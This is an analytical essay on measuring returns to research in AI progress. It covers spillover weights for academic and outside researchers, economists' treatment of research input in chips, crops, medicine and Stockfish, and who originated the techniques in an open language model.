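Weights estimated statistically could be wrong even with good data on every group's effort and on laboratories' efficiency, because the groups respond to the same opportunities. When chips become cheaper, universities run more experiments and laboratories train better models in the same year. Both would rise together even if the laboratories never read an academic paper, so the estimated weight for academics could reflect progress they did not cause.

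The economist Charles Manski named a closely related difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who sees only the movements of a person and a mirror image cannot tell which one causes the other. Likewise, if members of a group behave alike, we cannot tell from that alone whether they influence each other or share the same circumstances. Laboratories and universities also influence each other, since a famous commercial model attracts academics to the subject.

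Timing gives some evidence of whether academic work influenced laboratories. Griliches distrusts spillover estimates in which one industry's productivity rises in the same year as another's, because real spillovers should take longer and a business cycle could produce the same pattern. If academic work on a method grew first and laboratories' efficiency rose two years later, that would be better evidence of influence than a simultaneous rise, but not conclusive, since academics might respond to new opportunities sooner.

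Better evidence comes from events that change one group's research for reasons unrelated to technical opportunity. Bloom and colleagues use changes in American tax credits for research. When a state makes research cheaper, firms with laboratories there do more of it, and economists can check whether technically similar firms benefit. In Lucking and colleagues' data, this method cuts the estimated effect of outside research on market value by about two thirds, which suggests that much of the simple correlation came from shared conditions. But the estimated effect on productivity rises from 0.24 to 0.29. The bias therefore depends on which outcome is measured, so no standard discount can correct an AI estimate.

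A comparable test for AI would need a change that affected only one group. For example, if a government awarded computing time to universities by lottery, researchers could check whether commercial models improved faster in the subjects the winners worked on. The gains would have to be large enough to detect among everything else laboratories were doing, and the laboratories would have to disclose enough to match gains to subjects.

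Comparing frontier laboratories with each other doesn't solve the problem either. Griliches notes that firms in the same industry all draw on the same pool of knowledge, so comparing them cannot measure the pool's value. OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, and if those papers doubled both companies' efficiency, comparing the two would show no effect. The comparison could show an effect only if one company used the papers more than the other, and that effect would partly reflect absorptive capacity.

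There are also too few observations to estimate a separate effect for each group's research. Griliches considered this impossible with about twenty years of data on each of about twenty industries, so economists combine the series using proximity weights. AI has fewer groups but a shorter record, and its output series differ by large factors.

Changes in disclosure can make well-designed weights misleading. Suppose the true w stays at 0.1, but an analyst estimates it from the outside methods that laboratories acknowledge. If they acknowledge 60% of what they use in the first year and 30% in the next, the estimate falls from 0.06 to 0.03. With 3,000 laboratory researchers and 100,000 outsiders at the start, growing at the usual rates, true research input rises by 0.36 log points over the year, but measured input rises by only 0.15. If efficiency grows by 1.1 log points, the analyst gets an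 r of about 7 instead of 3.

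## Where economists drew the line in other industries

Economists have faced the same choice in industries with much longer records than AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it took to keep computer chips, crops and medicine improving. Their 2017 working paper gives more than one series for research input in most of these cases, so readers can see the effect of changing only the list of researchers.

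Economists start from spending instead of headcounts where possible. They divide research budgets by the average earnings of university graduates to get a number of "effective researchers", so a budget of $50 million counts as 1,000 people if graduates earn $50,000. This method includes equipment as well as staff. It also gives less weight to people who earn less, which helps if organisations hire the best researchers first.

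Their main results concern research productivity, which is the growth rate of A divided by the number of effective researchers. If A grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls by the same factor by which the number of effective researchers rises, so the size of the decline depends on which researchers are counted.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. To measure the research behind it, Bloom and colleagues collected the budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. Their baseline series includes all research at specialists such as Intel. Conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung also worked on unrelated products, so the series includes their research only in proportion to the share of their patents that were in semiconductors.

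The table compares the baseline with the alternatives. The last column divides 0.35 by the growth of each series to get a naive r.

| Research counted, 1971–2014 | Increase | Log points a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 0.068 | 5.1 |
| Baseline, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 26-fold | 0.076 | 4.6 |
| Only the semiconductor share of every firm's research | 8-fold | 0.048 | 7.3 |
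| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 11-fold | 0.056 | 6.3 |
| Intel's semiconductor research | 347-fold | 0.136 | 2.6 |
| Intel's and AMD's semiconductor research | 352-fold | 0.136 | 2.6 |

Narrowing a research series by subject and narrowing it by firm have opposite effects on measured growth here. Counting only semiconductor research makes growth slower, because firms branched out into other subjects. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010. Counting only Intel's research makes growth much faster, because the company accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

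When Intel was young, its industry did about 250 times as much research as it did. Unless Intel learned almost nothing from the rest of the industry, its own budget greatly understates the research behind its early chips and overstates how fast the relevant research grew. An analyst who matched the research to the record-holders might well choose the last row anyway, because Intel and AMD appear most often in the standard chart of Moore's law.

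The baseline changed a great deal while the work was in progress. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that research had risen 78-fold, which would give an r of about 3.5. That series left out IBM, AT&T, Toshiba and other large firms because nobody had yet separated their semiconductor research from the rest. By September the team had used patents to estimate the semiconductor research of conglomerates, and the increase had dropped to 18-fold. Intel's share of the 1971 total fell from 2.7% to 0.4%, so the estimate of the industry's early research had grown about sevenfold, because the draft had missed much of the research at older companies.

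Critics think the series still includes too much. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues prefer the 8-fold series and then suppose that half of today's semiconductor research concerns solar cells, sensors and other products that do not improve transistor density. That would leave a 4-fold increase and raise r to about 11. They turn the increase into a decrease by also supposing that researchers have become less talented and their firms more bureaucratic. They consider that outcome implausible and present it to show how much the result depends on assumptions. Patent data support the first step, but the later ones are guesses.

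### Crops and medicine

For crops, Bloom and colleagues used American public and private research from 1969 to 2009. Their narrow series covers only research on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad series adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Both leave out research on farm machinery, management and storage.

| Crop | Seed research, increase | With crop protection, increase | r, seed research | r, with crop protection |
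|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 5.3-fold | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 7.3-fold | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The values of r are naive estimates based on the yield growth implied by the paper's results. Including crop protection research raises r for every crop, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.5. For cotton, it reverses the main finding, because research productivity falls by a factor of 3.8 if only seed research counts but rises by a factor of about 1.7 if crop protection is included.

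The broad series fits the output better. Yields here are measured as the harvest per acre planted, so a pesticide that saves part of the crop raises yields just as a better seed does. Some seed research also depends on chemicals, since a plant bred to tolerate a herbicide is useful only to a farmer who sprays that herbicide. But the broad series is incomplete, because better machinery and management can raise yields too.

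Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the researchers working in that period, even though agricultural research adds to a stock of knowledge that affects yields for years afterwards. Ignoring this delay matters little when research grows steadily, but it matters more for a crop like cotton, whose yields grew nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning.

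In medicine, the team had no spending figures for individual diseases, so it counted publications, as some of the AI estimates do. Between 1975 and 2006, publications about cancer rose 3.5-fold, while those reporting clinical trials of cancer treatments rose 14-fold. Measured by years of life saved, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 using all cancer publications and 4.8 using only those reporting trials. For heart disease, the factors were 5.3 and 25. Trials are the last step before a treatment reaches patients, but counting only trials leaves out the laboratory biology that suggested the treatment. Counting all publications includes that biology, along with many papers that never helped a patient.

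### The cases they dropped

Bloom and colleagues chose their cases mainly by whether they could find matching data on progress and research. The price of light has one of the best output records of any technology. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the efficiency of lighting back to Babylonian times. Bloom and colleagues still gave up on this case, because improvements in lighting drew on so many kinds of research that they could not list the people responsible.

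Other cases failed for the same reason. Erdil and colleagues quote the team as saying that it reported "the cases in which we felt most confident". The boundary was therefore unusually easy to draw for chips, crops and medicine, and even there the alternatives differ by large factors. The uncertainty is probably greater in a typical industry.

### American or foreign researchers

The same problem arises for whole countries. Economists measure a country's technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Bloom and colleagues compare American productivity with the number of effective researchers that American research spending pays for. That number has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, or 0.043 log points a year. But American companies also use ideas from Germany and Japan, and this series leaves out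 the researchers there. In a 2002 study of American growth, Charles Jones instead counted researchers in several advanced economies.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that one might include international research but doubt it would change their conclusion. A rough calculation supports them. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%, which gives a naive r of 0.27. Suppose that foreign research contributed as much as American research did. The effect on r depends on how fast it grew:

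| Growth of foreign research | Growth of combined research | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.1% | 0.35 |
| 5.15% a year (same as American) | 5.15% | 0.27 |
| 7% a year | 6.1% | 0.23 |

For r to reach 1, foreign research would have had to shrink by more than 2% a year for 66 years. Counting foreign research could also lower r, if countries that rebuilt their research after the Second World War expanded it faster than America did.

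Bloom and colleagues include foreign research to different extents in different cases, mostly because of the data available. Their chip series covers firms worldwide, while their crop series covers only American research. Their figures for new drugs come from an American trade association, whose survey covers its members' research at home and abroad but misses what foreign companies do outside the United States.

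### A chess engine with a public log

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. Developers submit patches to a platform called Fishtest, which plays the new version against the old one. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests completed each day. They measured output by converting Stockfish's gains in Elo, the rating scale for chess strength, into equivalent savings in computing power. About 99 Elo points correspond to a doubling of efficiency.

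This gave them 255 efficiency measurements between 2013 and 2024, and daily figures for research input. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Epoch AI puts more weight on this result than on the estimates from image recognition and other fields, which are based on much less data.

The naive method fails badly here. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the main estimate. One reason is that λ is only about 0.39, which makes the method unreliable when growth is unsteady.

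Public testing removes several difficulties in counting researchers. The test log records patches from both volunteers and professionals, so nobody has to decide which employers to include. It also records failed patches, most of which a count of publications would miss. All the tests are attempts to improve Stockfish, the program whose efficiency the output series measures.

But the log starts only when somebody has an idea to test, so it omits the time a developer spent thinking and the work of another engine's programmers whose method the developer borrowed. In 2020 Stockfish's efficiency jumped when it adopted a small neural network for judging positions. Fishtest recorded the tests of that change, but not the decades of neural-network research that made it possible. The statistical model treats the jump as a rare stroke of luck, although part of it was a spillover from a much larger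 field.

The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of human effort, since it is closer to a count of experiments than of researchers. It depends on how much computing power is available to run the tests, and one developer with many small ideas can generate more tests than a team working on one large idea.

### Does the input series predict progress?

With enough data, an analyst can test whether a series has any connection to progress. Erdil and colleagues fit the law of motion twice, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, which would mean research effort has no effect. If the first version fits hardly any better than the second, the data give no reason to believe that the people in the series mattered.

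The American series fails the test because, even if research had no effect, an improvement in fit as large as the one observed would turn up about 13% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The series therefore gives little evidence that research raises productivity, though most economists believe it does. Stockfish passes, with a figure of 0.4%. Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions of the model to the first 80% of the Stockfish data and compared them on the rest. The version with research input gave the later data a likelihood about 16 times as high, a modest advantage for a dataset of that size.

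They could not run the test for image recognition, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers or linear programming, because each has only one figure for efficiency growth. In the other two of their six cases, one input series passed and one failed. Forethought's estimates for AI start from the untestable image-recognition series.

The American series fails partly because productivity and research both rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it hard to separate the effect of more research from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. By the rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues use, the 67 years of data are about as informative for this purpose as three independent observations. The Stockfish data work better because the amount of testing both rose and fell.

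Passing the test does not prove that a series has the right boundary. If the number of tests rises and falls with the number of people interested in computer chess, a count of those people might also pass. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since developers may test more when improvements seem easy to find. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that changed the amount of testing without otherwise affecting progress, but found none they could use.

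### Applying the lessons to AI

Bloom and colleagues could tolerate a rough boundary because they wanted to know whether research productivity had fallen, and for chips it fell with every data series they tried. They argue that ideas from outside the semiconductor industry strengthen their case, since uncounted help should make the industry's researchers look more productive. This argument would fail if outside help had been more important in the early years, but they know of no evidence that it was. Someone estimating r for AI wants to know whether it is above or below 1, so a rough boundary may not be good enough.

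Using the baseline series for the industry instead of Intel alone roughly doubles r. If widening the series from OpenAI to the whole field had the same effect, the estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's staff and computing power would become about 1.9. The true factor for AI could be larger or smaller, but a series built from one successful young company is likely to have the same bias, because analysts choose the company after it has succeeded. The January draft's 78-fold increase shows a similar risk in tracing the staff of today's frontier laboratories back in time, since older companies and universities may have done much of the early work.

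Two of the methods are harder to apply to AI. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate what share of IBM's research concerned chips, but patents are a poor guide to AI research. Dividing budgets by graduates' earnings also works poorly when pay for one kind of researcher rises much faster than pay for other graduates. If a laboratory doubled the salaries of the same 100 people while other graduates' pay stayed level, the series would show 200 effective researchers.

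AI is also more like lighting than corn. Language models have improved by drawing on work in computer vision, translation, statistics and programming for graphics chips, and no existing database records which parts of those fields mattered.

The method used for Stockfish may transfer better. A frontier laboratory could count the experiments its staff run each day and compare those counts with its own efficiency gains. Daily counts would provide far more data than yearly headcounts. The laboratory could then test whether the counts predict progress, and estimate λ instead of relying on the naive method. Outside ideas would still be counted only when someone at the laboratory tried them, so the laboratory would also need to record where each idea came from.

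## Tracing the techniques in a language model to the people who found them

The right spillover weight for outside researchers depends on how much of their work ends up in frontier models. One way to find out is to look up who published each technique a model uses. Frontier laboratories disclose too little about their best models for this, so we have to use an open model instead.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It ranks first or second on most coding and agent tests when compared with four other recent open models. The institute also released its training data, logs and code, so outsiders can see nearly everything that went into the models.

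### Sixteen techniques and their origins

The table lists the main published techniques behind K2-Horizon. For each one, it gives the paper researchers usually credit, the year it first became public, and where its authors worked at the time.

| Technique | What it does | Authors and year | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lets a model draw on the most relevant parts of its input | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 | Jacobs University Bremen, University of Montreal |
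| Adam optimiser | Sets the size of each training step separately for each parameter | Kingma and Ba, 2014 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto |
| Subword tokenisation | Splits rare words into common pieces | Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015 | University of Edinburgh |
| Residual connections | Let information skip layers | He and colleagues, 2015 | Microsoft |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers passed between layers in a steady range | Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016 | University of Toronto (Hinton also at Google) |
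| Mixture-of-experts layers | Use only a few specialised parts of the network for each token | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | Google |
| Transformer | Processes text with attention instead of one word at a time | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Google |
| Preference training | Learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| AdamW | Improves how Adam keeps parameters small | Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017 | University of Freiburg |
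| RMSNorm | Simplifies layer normalisation | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich |
| SwiGLU | Improves the activation function, which lets layers learn more than straight-line relationships | Shazeer, 2020 | Google |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents word order by rotating vectors | Su and colleagues, 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen |
| Compute-optimal scaling | Balances model size against the amount of training data | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | DeepMind |
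| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less movement of data in a chip's memory | Dao and colleagues, 2022 | Stanford University, University at Buffalo |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory by sharing stored data within attention | Ainslie and colleagues, 2023 | Google |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks | Rewards answers that a program can check | Lambert and colleagues, 2024 | Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit |

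Large industrial laboratories (Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft) published seven of the sixteen. Universities and a nonprofit published eight, and a smaller Chinese company published one.

This count depends on how finely the list divides the techniques. K2-Horizon also relies on two methods for spreading training across many chips, one from Nvidia and one from Microsoft. Adding them would bring the industrial share to nine of eighteen. Leaving out AdamW and RMSNorm instead, because they refine earlier ideas, would make it seven of fourteen.

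The models also use some of the techniques only loosely. For compute-optimal scaling, a rule for planning training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens of text per parameter. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 680 per parameter, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one. The institute used preference training only to stop some of its smaller models from repeating themselves.

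Counting citations instead would favour industry much more. *K2-Horizon* cites seven papers when it lists the established parts of its architecture, and six of them are from Google. Its description of the training set-up names AdamW and FlashAttention, both from universities, but doesn't cite the papers that introduced them, so spillover weights based on citations would miss both.

### Retraining models with older parts

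A simple count gives RMSNorm the same credit as the transformer. To weight techniques by their effect, somebody has to measure how much computing power each one saves.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and retrained it with its parts swapped for older versions, one at a time. They measured how much more computing power each altered model needed to predict text equally well.

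| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Basic gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| Original position encoding to rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Older activation function to SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
| Layer normalisation to RMSNorm | 1.09-fold |
| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

The largest gain in this table comes from moving the normalisation step, which is not among the sixteen techniques listed. This saved far more computing power than RMSNorm did. Several teams made the change in the late 2010s, including OpenAI in GPT-2, and it is hard to say who deserves the credit.

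Mixture-of-experts layers are difficult to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain based on other research. They also cite a finding that poor tokenisation can raise training costs by 68%, but left tokenisation out of their totals because the evidence was too uncertain. Papers that propose a technique tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it, so weights taken from the original papers would be too high.

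The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33, or 2.7 when taken from individual training runs instead of fitted trends. One explanation is that parts from the same period work better together, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in models of its own time.

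The gains from newer techniques may overlap less. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested several of these techniques, including expert layers, extra normalisation and the Muon optimiser, together in small models and found that the main gains mostly combined. When gains overlap, the credit each technique gets depends on the order in which an analyst adds the techniques.

### Gains that grow with computing power

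Together, these small-scale gains fell far short of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some techniques save more computing power in larger models. They compared transformers and LSTMs over a range of sizes. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

These are the experiments behind the gains mentioned earlier, of 6-fold in tiny runs and 26-fold in larger ones. The results for each design fit a curve of the form

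loss − 1.9 = a · C^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1.9 is the estimated minimum for any model on this data. C is computing power, and a is a constant for each design. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as computing power grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

An LSTM needs computing power proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with computing power C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in computing power. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, which suggests that the later changes help by about the same factor at any size.

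The other gain that depends on scale came from changing the balance between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models. A developer with ten times as much computing power would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 work on compute-optimal scaling showed that both should grow about equally, which means roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the resulting gain from published formulas, without training any models.

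Gundlach and colleagues first estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold, and their 2026 conference abstract gives the same figure. A later revision of the paper lowers it to 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the shares in the table are based on the logarithms of the gains, which can be added.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
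| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else measured | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The first version also extended the estimate to 2025, with similar shares. The total was 21,400-fold, with the transformer contributing 846-fold and rebalancing nearly tenfold.

The totals are far less certain than the ranking. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations per model, and Epoch AI objects that extrapolating to frontier models with 10^23 goes five orders of magnitude beyond the data. In the revised paper, changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, with the small-scale results held fixed, gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and rebalancing account for most of the gain throughout that range.

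In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach checked the small-scale results against a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. The contest results imply that efficiency at that size grew about 1.6-fold a year, almost exactly what the retraining experiments suggest for small models. But for 2019 to 2023 alone, the contest implies a 6.8-fold gain, compared with 2.9-fold from the experiments. Some contest tricks do not work on larger models, though Gundlach thinks the experiments probably missed some real innovations too.

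Gains that depend on scale also make A harder to interpret. Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with a budget that grows 4.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, even though nobody had discovered anything. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would not grow at all. A laboratory whose training runs stopped growing would lose this part of the measured progress, however many researchers it had.

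### The outsiders' share under each weighting

If whoever first published a technique gets the credit for its gain, large industrial laboratories get about 97% of the revised total. Google gets 72% for the transformer and about 9% for the assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts layers, and DeepMind gets 16% for rebalancing. Even if outsiders got all of the remaining 3%, weighting by gain would cut their share from 56% to 3%.

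Ho and colleagues' older statistical analysis gives a more even split. They valued the transformer at almost two years of progress and rebalancing at 8 to 16 months. Together, these account for 24% to 30% of the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. If the other fourteen techniques in the list contributed equally to the rest, outsiders would get about 47%. Equal contributions are unlikely, but the calculation shows how much the industrial share depends on the estimated value of the transformer.

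The retraining study also leaves part of the gain unexplained, because its revised total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. If that missing factor is real and outsiders produced all of it, their share would rise from 3% to 21%.

Better training data could account for much of what is missing. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model a million times as efficient. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. Gundlach is more sceptical about data in a later analysis. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 model on one test with about a tenth of the training text, but Gundlach attributes much of that saving to using the text better, and only a two- to fourfold gain to its quality.

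Improvements in data are also harder to trace than improvements in design. The Institute of Foundation Models generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for K2-Horizon, using methods and models from many groups. The list of sixteen techniques includes none of this work.

### Who made the transformer possible

Google's 2017 transformer combined several earlier techniques: attention from Bremen and Montreal, residual connections from Microsoft, layer normalisation from Toronto, the Adam optimiser and subword tokens. Crediting Google with the whole 352-fold gain leaves no credit for the researchers who developed them.

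One alternative is to divide the gain into four equal shares, one for the transformer's overall design and one for each of the three earlier parts that distinguished it from an ordinary LSTM. Universities would then get half of the transformer's share, for attention and layer normalisation. Adam and subword tokenisation would get no credit, because Gundlach and colleagues also used both in their LSTM. Many LSTMs of the time used other optimisers, so comparing the transformer with those would give Adam some credit.

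The next table shows what each way of assigning credit would imply for r. It uses the earlier illustrative figures of 3,000 laboratory researchers and 100,000 outsiders, and assumes that the outsiders' share of credit equals their share of research input.

| How credit is assigned | Outsiders' share | Implied w | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| By gain, to the first publisher | 3% | 0.001 | 1.3 |
| The same, with the unexplained gain credited to outsiders | 21% | 0.008 | 1.6 |
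| By gain, with the transformer's share divided | 39% | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| Both adjustments | 51% | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| By number of techniques | 56% | 0.04 | 2.4 |

All of these weights are well below 0.1, but r nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The range is also only a rough guide to the present, because most of these techniques date from years when the laboratories were much smaller and universities could more easily run experiments at frontier scale.

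There is no clearly correct way to divide credit for the transformer's gain between attention and the new design. If both were essential, removing either would have lost the entire gain. By that test, each would deserve full credit, and the credits would add up to 200%. An equal split adds up to 100%, but its best justification is convenience.

The largest past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. Tadepalli lists rebalancing model size and data among the easy gains that AI research has already used up, since each idea can be found only once. Part of that gain came from one industrial laboratory correcting another's advice. If nothing as large as the transformer is found again, smaller improvements will make up more of the total, and many of those have come from outside.

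### Near-simultaneous discoveries

Credit for being first can exaggerate how much a discovery mattered. The paper on attention appeared in September 2014. The next month, DeepMind published its neural Turing machine and Facebook published memory networks, both of which also let a network look up relevant stored information. If either line of work would soon have led to the same method, the university researchers sped up the discovery of attention by months rather than years.

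The same test can reduce industrial laboratories' credit. Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss academic institute, published highway networks in May 2015, seven months before Microsoft published residual connections. Highway networks also let information skip layers, but used adjustable gates to control how much got through. Microsoft's version was simpler and became the standard. Crediting IDSIA instead of Microsoft would lower the industrial count from seven techniques to six.

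SwiGLU includes a function that at least three groups proposed separately. Researchers at Berkeley and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago described it in 2016, a group in Japan described it in early 2017, and Google found it later that year with an automated search. The function would probably have become available at about the same time even if one of these groups had not found it.

Applying the test of delay requires knowing how close each rival was, but unfinished projects rarely leave a public record. The transformer is the most important case and one of the hardest to judge, because nobody knows whether another group would have built something similar in 2018 or several years later.

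### Making an idea work at scale

A first publication often shows only that an idea works in a small model. Training a large one takes much more work, and the people who do it get no credit in the list of techniques. While training K2-Horizon's largest model, the institute's engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually because the loss had suddenly jumped. At one point in the training, the system restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going further back solved the problem.

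Making a published technique work at scale sometimes requires a new idea. Researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which widen the path that residual connections provide. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training often became unstable when many of these layers were stacked, so DeepSeek used a modified version that limits how much the signal can grow. If credit went to whoever published first, ByteDance would receive it, although the original version did not work reliably at the size DeepSeek needed.

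Much of the transformer's gain likewise arrived only when companies paid for larger training runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the first version of the retraining study implies about a 91-fold advantage over LSTMs at the computing power used for the original transformer in 2017. Most of the later increase came from bigger budgets. Anyone using an input series that counts only people would attribute that increase to researchers, even though it depended on spending.

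Weighting by saved operations also undervalues techniques that make large models practical. FlashAttention performs essentially the same calculation as ordinary attention, so it gets no credit in this kind of estimate. Gundlach estimates that improvements of this type cut the cost of training GPT-2 by a little over twofold between 2019 and 2024, though the data are noisy enough that the true effect could be close to zero. These improvements are probably most valuable because they let researchers train models that would otherwise be too large or slow. FlashAttention came mostly from Stanford, so this weighting understates what universities contributed.

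### Techniques that nobody can trace

An open model can contain only published techniques and those its own developers invented. Closed models may also contain methods that other laboratories have never disclosed. Suppose a frontier model used the same sixteen techniques plus eight secret ones that its own staff had found. Industrial laboratories would then account for 15 of the 24 techniques, or 63%, instead of 44%. The shares by gain would depend on how much the secret techniques saved.

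People may already be crediting the wrong researchers for reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. In 2022, researchers at Salesforce rewarded a programming model for passing tests. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems, without explaining how it was trained. The Allen Institute for AI gave the method its usual name two months later. OpenAI may have learned from published work like Salesforce's, but the public record does not show how much of the method its researchers discovered themselves.

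## Academic researchers

Universities published seven of the sixteen techniques traced in K2-Horizon, and they train many of the people frontier laboratories hire. They also employ far more AI researchers than the laboratories do, so giving each academic even a small weight can change r.

Academics produce most AI publications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 68.1% of 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation to universities and 11.5% to companies. Companies alone produced six of that year's 100 most-cited AI papers, down from 17 in 2021, though this may be because they are publishing less of their best work.

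Most academic papers have little to do with frontier efficiency. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Academics led 4,851 of the papers on foundation models (large, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), and industry led 1,425. Only 13.3% of these foundation model papers concerned pretraining, the main training run. Foundation models were the subject of 34.6% of accepted papers in 2024, so roughly 5% of papers at these conferences dealt with pretraining them. Some of the others could still raise A, for example by making a finished model cheaper to run.

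*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and labels seven of them (19%) academic, compared with 44% for universities in the K2-Horizon list. Barnett's list includes many methods for spreading training across chips, which companies mostly develop, and omits older foundations such as attention. Companies also tend to cite themselves. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its model.

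The dates in Barnett's list suggest that the academic share has fallen. Academics produced four of the ten innovations from before 2020 but only three of the 26 since then.

### Computing power at universities

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, for days at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relies on survey data from 2024 and adds that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

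Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. However, only about a sixth of papers stated a number, and nearly half of the authors the researchers could check had used more GPUs than their paper reported. Industry papers did not clearly use more GPUs than academic ones, but this is probably weak evidence about industry laboratories' total resources, because these laboratories do not publish their largest experiments.

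Some academics can use much more computing power. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US government-funded workshop, describes shared campus clusters with a few hundred GPUs. A pilot programme for a national AI research resource supported about 900 American research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the government awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But access is uneven. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national systems between 2014 and 2023.

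Universities now train very few leading models. Of the 95 models from 2025 that Epoch AI considered notable, Stanford HAI attributes 87 to industry, five to joint teams and one to academia. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics built about 65% of the models that used the most computing power for their time in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s.

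These figures show who can afford to train large models, but not who discovers the methods, because a company can build a notable model around a university's optimiser. Six of the seven academic innovations in Barnett's list took fewer than 10^21 operations to develop, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Only 12 of the 29 industrial innovations took so few.

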